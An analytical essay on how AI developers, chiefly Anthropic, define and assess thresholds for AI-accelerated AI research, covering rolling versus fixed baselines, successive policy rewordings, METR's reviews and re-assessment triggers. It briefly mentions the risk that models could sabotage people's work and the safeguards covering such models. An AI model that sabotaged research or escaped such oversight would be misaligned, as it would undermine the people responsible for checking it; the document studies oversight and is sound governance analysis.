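Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, describes a similar loosening of the rules for the shuttle's main engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. By his reconstruction, the original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. NASA then began applying the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. For one set of turbine blades, it dropped the doubling and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Finally, NASA could argue that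 only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Each change had an argument behind it, but together they removed most of the safety margin.

Past success also persuaded people more than it should have. According to Feynman, engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% (0.99^24), so this record could hardly show which estimate was better. A developer that has let AI agents run its experiments for a year without an accident has equally weak evidence about rare disasters.

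NASA's original standard was clear: the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Engineers could see the damage when they inspected the boosters, but the standard shifted because each decision became a precedent for the next. To prevent this, NASA needed someone who still applied the original standard and could run tests without depending on the project's engineers. Better definitions and instruments would not have been enough. NASA made many reforms after Challenger, but its safety offices still depended on the programmes they oversaw. In 2003, after years of treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem, it lost the shuttle Columbia because foam insulation had struck the wing.

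The pattern is easy to see after an accident, but some relaxing of standards is ordinary learning. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle with faults in many parts on every mission, and engineers would never have flown it if they had treated every surprise as an emergency. Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times, and a rewording could reflect either better understanding or a gradual lowering of standards like NASA's. Outsiders can better judge which it is if the company explains what it has learned about the danger and also tests its models against the old wording.

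### Isn't any exact line arbitrary?

An exact threshold is arbitrary only within a range of sensible choices, and having no threshold would usually be worse than having any of them. Someone may object that if a factor of 2 calls for stronger protections, a factor of 1.99 should as well. The law has the same difficulty with ages and speeds. In many countries people can vote at 18, although their judgment doesn't suddenly improve at that age. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50. Legislators could reasonably have set that limit at 45 or 55, but not at 500.

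Choosing a number makes the tolerance premise false. Once the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour, not everyone who may drive at some speed may also drive slightly faster, so a driver can't justify a much higher speed by adding one kilometre an hour at a time. The limit is also the kind of stopping point that Quinn recommended, because legislators choose it before any particular driver is in a hurry.

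These laws also use the right quantity. A voting age, for example, is based on all the years since birth. If the law instead required a person to have become notably older since last week, nobody would ever qualify.

Measurement is easier for the law than for AI developers. A birth certificate settles a person's age, and police can check a driver's speed with radar. A developer mostly measures its own research, using much less precise methods and with a strong interest in the result. Enforcement can also drift, even when the limit is an exact number. If police routinely ignore drivers slightly over the speed limit, drivers learn to treat the higher speed as the real limit.

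A threshold with an exact number can also contain vague terms. Anthropic's threshold specifies a doubling, but assessors still have to decide which AI contributions count as "significant" and whether automation explains enough of the change. Two careful assessors could agree on every measurement and still disagree on those questions. Some researchers would prefer to set the threshold at an event that changes the process qualitatively, such as the removal of the last human bottleneck, but they would also have to define that event precisely enough for assessors to recognise it.

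## Comparing with a fixed past period or with the previous model

A threshold of "twice as fast" also needs a baseline. A developer could compare its current research speed with its speed under the previous model, under the last model that went through a full assessment, or during a fixed past period. The first two baselines are rolling, meaning they move forward as new models arrive, while the third is fixed.

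This choice matters a lot in the example of ten releases that each speed up research by 8%. Suppose one developer acts when research has sped up by 10% since its previous model, a second when research has sped up by 25% since the last full assessment, and a third when research is twice as fast as at the start.

| Release | Speed relative to previous model | Speed relative to last fully assessed model | Speed relative to the start |
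| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.26 (full assessment) | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.26 (full assessment) | 1.59 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.85 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 1.26 (full assessment) | 1.999 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.16 (threshold crossed) |

The developer that compares each model only with the previous one never acts, while the one that compares it with the last fully assessed model carries out a new full assessment at releases 3, 6 and 9, because the small gains add up. But if its assessors ask only what has changed since the last assessment, they find a gain of 26% each time and may consider each one tolerable. They have to compare with the start to see that research has doubled in speed.

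Rolling comparisons are still useful. A single release that sped up research by 40% would stand out against the previous model, even though the total speedup might still be well below a factor of 2. The last full assessment is also a sensible baseline for deciding when to reassess. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last model that was comprehensively assessed. If it was, they assessed it against thresholds that did not change with each release.

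### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which experts use a rolling baseline without noticing. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. The stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts work, and that generation treats the smaller stocks as normal.

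If a fish stock shrinks by 40% during each career, four generations of scientists in a row will correctly report a loss of 40%, but only 13% of the original fish will remain (0.6 to the fourth power). Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously as evidence of what once lived in the sea. In one, a colleague's grandfather complained in the 1920s that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Someone who first saw those waters decades later would have had no reason to think tuna were missing.

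In AI, the baseline can shift within a few years. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up from internal models at about twelve times. They can only estimate this by remembering how long the same work took them without AI, and a researcher who joined in 2026 may never have done it without AI.

Experiments can drift in the same way. METR's trial of Fable 5 measured a 1.8-fold speed-up over Opus 4.6 on one research task. If the next trial compares Fable 5 with its successor, and a third compares that successor with the model after it, each could measure another 1.8-fold gain. The total speed-up on that task would be 5.8-fold, but no single trial would have measured it. METR could avoid this by keeping Opus 4.6 as the comparison for as long as Anthropic makes it available.

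### How Anthropic's reference period changed

Anthropic first compared progress with a fixed past period. Its March 2025 policy set the higher of two research thresholds at two years' worth of progress in a single year, based on the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model.

Anthropic estimated the average pace from three components. Training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of roughly 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that pace within a single year would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to a threshold of about 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If the true factor was 2, the threshold should have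 been about 550, and if it was 4, about 2,200.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the 2018–2024 reference period but dropped the arithmetic. It set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) adopted the first meaning.

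The productivity reading would have been much easier to satisfy. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and every one implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. If Kwa is right, Anthropic would have crossed a productivity threshold by the middle of 2026 at the latest.

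The April version also replaced the dates with the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research. Anthropic said on its website that the month's edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's own changelog. The changelog is more accurate, because outsiders can at least try to estimate the pace of 2018 to 2024 from public records, but nobody can observe how fast AI research would have gone in 2026 without AI.

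### Turning growth into an acceleration factor

The April version also added the footnote in which doubling the pace of a year with ninefold growth gives 81-fold growth, because two years of growth then happen in one (9 × 9 = 81). For any other year, the acceleration factor is the logarithm of that year's growth divided by the logarithm of a baseline year's growth. With Anthropic's numbers, this is log 81 ÷ log 9 = 2.

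The same reasoning applies to METR's time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the recent pace of roughly tenfold a year is about twice as fast as the original pace of 3.3-fold a year, since two years at the original pace would give about elevenfold growth (3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 11).

Whether a year's growth crosses the threshold can depend on the choice of baseline. If effective compute grows 100-fold, the acceleration factor is 2.1 against a ninefold baseline but only 1.3 against the 35-fold baseline of March 2025. Anthropic offered the ninefold figure only as an illustration, and the figure leaves out improvements made after training, so the company did not lower its threshold from 1,000-fold to 81-fold growth. But Anthropic no longer gives an estimate of the baseline rate with the threshold, so outsiders can't work out how much growth would cross it.

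### The July 2026 test and its equivalents elsewhere

In July 2026 Anthropic added another comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has observed without significant AI contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so one unusually large step can't raise the bar by itself.

| Policy | Reference point | Speed-up required |
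| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Average pace, early 2018 to early 2024 | Double |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pace of 2018–2024 | Double |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Pace expected without significant AI contributions | Double |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | That expected pace, and the fastest extended pace observed without significant AI contributions | Double both |
| OpenAI ("Critical"), April 2025 | Pace of 2024 | Fivefold |
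| Google DeepMind (acceleration level), April 2026 | "Historical rates", with no dates | "Substantially" faster |

The pace of progress changed during 2024, OpenAI's reference year. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in the middle to latter part of that year, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's own models were responsible for most of the change. A fivefold speed-up over the pace of early 2024 would be only about 2.5-fold over the pace at the end of the year, and OpenAI's "Critical" level could refer to a fivefold speed-up over either pace.

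Google's wording doesn't specify the period, so "historical rates" could mean the decade before reasoning models or the two years before each assessment. An assessor who always used the latest two years would be comparing against a rolling baseline, and a steady acceleration might never look substantial.

### When steady progress does not count

Anthropic added the July comparison so that constant or slowing AI progress does not count as a dramatic acceleration just because it would be far slower still without AI. Under the April wording, it could have counted, because Anthropic compared actual progress only with the progress it would expect without AI.

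Suppose a developer's models gained 20 points a year on some capabilities index before AI helped much with research. Chips then become scarce and easy ideas run out, so progress without AI would fall to 10 points a year, but AI keeps it at 20. That is twice what it would have been, which satisfies the April comparison. But it is no faster than the best earlier pace, so it fails the July comparison, which would require 40 points a year.

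Anthropic justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. If the other causes of slowdown keep cancelling out the help from AI, there could be a strong argument that progress will continue at the same pace rather than take off. Steady progress also leaves safety teams as much time as they had before. The exclusion also has a practical advantage, because an observed past rate is easier to check than a hypothetical rate without AI.

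However, this balance might not last. In the example, if the chip shortage ended and AI still doubled the progress people could make alone, the pace would jump from 20 to 40 points a year without any improvement in the models. A developer that had waited for visible acceleration would then have to start on security projects that can take years.

Some of the dangers depend on how much of the research AI does, even if the research doesn't speed up. As ideas get harder to find, keeping progress steady requires AI systems to do more and more of the work, including the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic's other condition, that its models could replace all of its research staff, would be met only at the very end of this process. A separate threshold covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could commit serious sabotage, so the exclusion would not leave such systems without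 safeguards. Anthropic's reason justifies treating steady progress differently from acceleration, but it doesn't justify ignoring how much that progress depends on AI.

In April, Anthropic asked whether continuing the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration. In July, it also changed that phrase to "seems likely to". This edit and the new comparison both make the threshold harder to cross, which is a good reason to judge the July models by the April wording as well.

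### What can go wrong with a fixed period

Comparing with a fixed past period requires good records from that period, and for AI these are poor. Epoch AI could extend its capabilities index back only to March 2022, and to do so it had to add an earlier result for one old model, GPT-3.5. The index therefore misses the first four years of Anthropic's original six-year period. Few benchmarks cover a long enough span of models, because a test that an early model could partly pass is usually too easy for a recent one.

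Effective compute doesn't remove this difficulty. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as the extra computation a team would have needed to match the later model with the algorithms available when the earlier one was built. The team is assumed to have about three months to adapt those algorithms. Researchers could estimate this gain reasonably well by experiment for two models built a few months apart. But to compare a 2026 model with a 2018 one, they would have to guess how 2018 methods would have performed at a scale nobody has tried.

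The growth of computing power can also change after the reference period ends. Suppose a developer's training computation now grew only twofold a year instead of 4.2-fold, while algorithms and post-training kept improving as before. By Anthropic's March 2025 formula, its progress would be about 0.8 times the baseline rate. AI would then have to speed up that progress about 2.5-fold for the company to reach a threshold meant to indicate a twofold speedup. Faster growth in computation would reduce the speedup needed, but raising it from 4.2-fold to 8.4-fold a year would increase progress to only 1.2 times the baseline rate.

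An expected rate without AI can allow for such changes, and this is the best argument for Anthropic's April revision. It can also allow for advances like reasoning models, which sped up progress in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. The speedup from that one advance, compared with the pace from 2018 to early 2024, might have been mistaken for the effect of automated research, even though people had made the advance.

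A developer also has to decide whose past progress to compare against. Anthropic refers to the fastest progress "we've observed", which could mean progress in its own models or across the industry. nostalgebraist reads the public scores as showing that Anthropic's models started improving about twice as fast in late 2025, a year or so after OpenAI's had done the same. On that reading, Anthropic's gain was much smaller relative to the pace OpenAI had already reached. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar gap in METR's assessment, where the estimate fell from about 2 to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

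nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply late to benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models. METR, which saw internal evidence, tentatively attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The scores alone can't settle this, because both explanations predict the same bend in Anthropic's line.

Finally, AI may already have been helping during the reference period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began rising in 2025, after Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. This suggests that AI help had little effect on a baseline ending in 2024, although models were already producing and grading training data by then, which a count of merged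 code doesn't include.

METR's baseline for Anthropic is more likely to include speedup from AI. According to Mowshowitz, it ran from March 2024 to October 2025, so its last eight months came after the change in coding. If AI had already sped up progress by an average of 10% over the whole baseline, a measured factor of 1.9, which is below Anthropic's threshold, would mean a true factor of 2.1 (1.9 × 1.1), which is above it.

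Anthropic's current wording leaves assessors to decide which past years had no "significant" AI contributions. An assessor used to agents that write most of the code may consider the help from 2025's coding assistants insignificant. Assessors would then include the faster progress of 2025 in the baseline, and a year later they might include that of 2026. Anthropic could prevent this by naming the years it considers free of significant AI help and publishing the rate of progress it measured in them.

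## Anthropic's threshold decisions from November 2025 to November 2026

Between November 2025 and early November 2026, Anthropic assessed a series of models and concluded each time that the automated-research threshold had not been met. On November 10, 2026, it told investors that the threshold had been met. The evidence and the wording of the threshold changed several times over that period.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

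When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its policy still had two research thresholds. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one was two years' worth of progress in a single year. In the model's system card, which reports how the model was tested, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached even the lower threshold, but warned that reaching it was becoming difficult to rule out.

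Anthropic had been using a set of research and engineering tasks to show that its models were below the threshold, reasoning that a model which failed them could not do a researcher's job. Opus 4.5 scored close to the maximum on all of them, which made the decision difficult. The tests could no longer rule out that the model could do the job, though high scores didn't show that it could, because the job involves much more than such tasks. Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude also gave a median estimate that it doubled their productivity.

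Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and reached the ceiling on most of the tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

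Five of them had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up and reported that these five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It expected such assessments to "become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

Anthropic used the survey again in its first Risk Report, a company-wide account of catastrophic risks from its models, dated February 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey too weak to support Anthropic's argument. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

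Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups could only shift the result toward less risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but people may hesitate to give a worrying answer face to face. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one person did not say.

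The survey's wording may have influenced staff too. It began by telling them that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work, based on its earlier experiments with programmers. But those programmers tended to overestimate how much AI helped them, so this particular weakness could have made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was.

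METR's broadest objection, which a better survey would not have resolved, was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing. Research could speed up enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use on release day. When METR shared its finished review with Anthropic on April 27, the company had already announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

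As a precaution against being wrong, Anthropic prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work and on the safeguards against this. Its policy required that kind of argument only for models that had crossed the lower threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, its threshold no longer referred to an entry-level researcher. The policy adopted in February required the company to determine whether the model could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that it could not, though with less confidence than for earlier models.

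The jump in Anthropic's capabilities index made this verdict harder to reach. The company answered that it had traced the gains it could identify to human research, and that staff who used Mythos Preview every day did not find it close to replacing them. The first argument concerns how people built the model, so it provides little evidence of how quickly research would go once everyone could use it. The second is more relevant, but as METR had just pointed out, a model can speed up research a great deal before it replaces anyone.

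Outside estimates from the time support the verdict. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Even if all research labour had sped up that much, Cotra's square-root rule implies that algorithms would have improved only about 1.26 times as fast. Mythos Preview would have had to be a very large improvement on its predecessors to double the pace of overall progress.

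### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering its models up to July 15. By then, the July wording of the threshold, which added a comparison to the fastest past progress, was in force. Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests.

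The company also tried to separate what had started the acceleration from what was sustaining it. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but also believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". Both could be true if, for example, a new training method sped up progress for a while and AI labour maintained the new pace as the method's easy gains ran out.

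Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

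No developer can measure its progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but it would have described an estimate of 1.3 equally accurately, and the two estimates require very different levels of preparation. METR argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its review of this part of the report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

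METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after the date the report covered. METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models takes about that long to double. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, had the authority to request an external review of the report but did not do so.

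### What METR found inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study assessing AI acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026. The work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

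METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees got access, which let it include models that Anthropic had never released.

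The newer internal models continued the faster trend, which made a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for a later model in Anthropic's Haiku series estimated about 1.7, and the new data raised the estimate to 1.9.

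| METR's estimate of progress since October 2025 | Multiple of the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the method spaces the hardest tasks further apart, recent models appear to have improved faster. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show which one is right.

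METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

The overall judgment also relies on other internal evidence. Most of the team settled on a factor of about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can check the result, and METR was unsure how far it extended to other work.

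METR then estimated how much of this acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. METR described this figure as a guess.

The interviews show why a more precise answer was not possible. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Staff estimated a twelvefold speed-up in informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon.

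Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders now have to trust METR on the share due to AI, which Anthropic's threshold depends on. METR itself wrote that they must rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

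### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. In the first version of its prospectus, filed on October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had occurred. In an amended version on November 2, it added that this had happened before. It also said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

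On November 9 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. A day later, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

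The policy allows this, since the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The rule also makes sense, because benchmark scores reveal faster research only after the research has produced a better model, so a company that waited for them would always act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them and when. METR had seen forecasts but could not publish them.

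Four days before the second amendment, Cotra had argued that no forecast was necessary because Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra reads the policy as setting two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that automation is responsible. METR had found progress at about twice the old rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which in Cotra's view met both conditions.

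This argument is persuasive if METR's reference period is the right one and a central estimate is enough. But the policy also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's figures fall short of doubling that rate. A factor of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9 over the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes account for 0.18, and progress without AI would run at 1.18 times the old rate. AI has then multiplied progress by only about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). For AI to double it, the measured factor would have to reach about 2.7, near the top of METR's confidence interval.

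Cotra's reading still has some support in the text. Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, a condition that would be unnecessary if AI had to account for all of it. The 80% is also a guess, and METR's reference period already included some help from AI, which makes the measured factor too low. On the public evidence, Anthropic could reasonably have declared the threshold met by observation in early November, but could also have defended waiting.

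### Repeated under-calling, caution or a moving definition?

Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed an acceleration only afterwards, which is the best evidence that it underestimated the acceleration. Its reporting choices also tended to make the risk look smaller. It followed up only the worrying answers in the staff survey, counted a missing answer as a no, and published "less than a factor of 2" when its private report treated more than 2 as plausible. Random errors would sometimes have made the risk look larger. These choices don't prove that Anthropic intended to mislead, and it gave METR the material that exposed them, but they suggest that its public estimates tend to be somewhat low.

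The verdicts have held up better than the reporting. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and most of the researchers best placed to judge leaned toward Anthropic's conclusion about the July models. People outside the company did not foresee the acceleration either. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial one, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic also repeatedly warned that its verdicts were becoming less certain, and it declared the threshold met before it believed its current models showed a doubling, although it could have cited METR's figure of 1.4 as a reason to wait.

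Caution can mean waiting for strong evidence before announcing an effect, as scientists do, or preparing for a danger before anyone has proved it exists, as safety engineers do. Until November, Anthropic's verdicts mostly followed the scientists' approach, with the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 as an exception. Under the safety engineers' approach, July's central estimate of just below 2 would have been enough to start strengthening protections, whether the true figure was above or below 2.

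It is also hard to treat the verdicts as a single series, because Anthropic was not answering the same question each time.

| Date | Subject | Main question under the policy | Anthropic's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Can it do an entry-level researcher's whole job? | No, but difficult to rule out |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Can it do that job, perhaps after three months of modest improvements? | No |
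| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Can it compress two years of progress into one? | No, with less confidence |
| August 2026 | Models up to July 15 | Has AI doubled the pace of progress, including compared with the best past pace? | Not yet |
| November 9, 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Does this model meet the July threshold? | No, but uncertain |
| November 10, 2026 | The company's research | Does Anthropic observe or expect a doubling? | Yes, it expects one |

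The most important change came between February and April, when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against a different threshold from the entry-level test it had used for Opus 4.6. Five of 16 people had initially hesitated to rule out that test for Opus 4.6, and ruling it out for Mythos Preview, a stronger model, would have been harder. There was a good argument for the change, since the pace of progress is more closely tied to the danger than the automation of any one job is, and METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking acceleration that falls short of full automation. But the change also meant that Anthropic could keep answering "no" while its models passed the point at which it had originally planned to act.

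Anthropic declared the threshold met under the July wording, even though it was harder to satisfy than the April wording. The revisions may have delayed that declaration by some months.

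## What makes a new assessment due

A developer also needs a re-assessment trigger, a rule that states how much change, or how much time, makes the next full assessment due. Until 2026, one of Anthropic's triggers was a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last full assessment. If each update to a model adds 30%, five updates bring effective compute to 3.7 times that of the last fully assessed model (1.3 to the fifth power), and a sixth brings it to 4.8 times. A full assessment is then due, even though the sixth update added the same percentage as each of the others.

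Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that stayed below the fourfold threshold in a preliminary check needed no further testing, but it did not become the new reference point. If it had, each update would have been compared only with the one before it, and a series of 30% updates would never have reached the threshold.

### From a number to a calendar

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements. It also called for a buffer, so that a model would fail the tests while it still needed six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. If a model only just passed, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next assessment and would still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach that level.

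In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it extended the three-month limit to six months. It explained that the short interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. This was a fair reason, because hurried testers can miss a model's abilities.

Anthropic also dropped the fixed buffer because it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. Staff instead made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model was barely below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready.

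The trigger's fourfold clause covered gains from the main training run, and its time limit covered gains from post-training and scaffolding. Anthropic used calendar time for post-training and scaffolding gains because it had no way to measure them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the numerical trigger. Under its current policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models and activities up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. A separate analysis is also due within 30 days of a finding that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models already analysed.

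### How much change each rule lets through

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × log 4 ÷ log g months to grow fourfold. The table applies this formula to the baseline year in Anthropic's worked example, in which effective compute grows ninefold, and to years with faster growth.

| Growth per year | Acceleration factor | Months until fourfold growth | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
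| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9× | 1 | 7.6 | 1.7× | 3× |
| 27× | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.3× | 5.2× |
| 81× | 2 | 3.8 | 3× | 9× |
| 729× | 3 | 2.5 | 5.2× | 27× |

When assessments follow a fixed calendar, more change happens between them as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, the change between two six-monthly assessments goes from threefold to ninefold. A rule that makes a new assessment due after each fourfold change instead shortens the interval from 7.6 months to 3.8.

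The 2024 policy made an assessment due after six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever came first. At ninefold growth a year, the six-month limit came first. The fourfold limit would come first only if growth exceeded 16-fold a year, which corresponds to an acceleration factor of about 1.26. Anthropic's decision to drop the fourfold limit therefore made no difference at the old pace, but METR put the company's acceleration factor at about 2 by October 2026. If effective compute sped up as much as METR's capability scores did, the old policy would now require an assessment every 3.8 months.

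The three-month limit of 2023 was stricter than either. It would have come before the fourfold clause until the acceleration factor passed 2.5.

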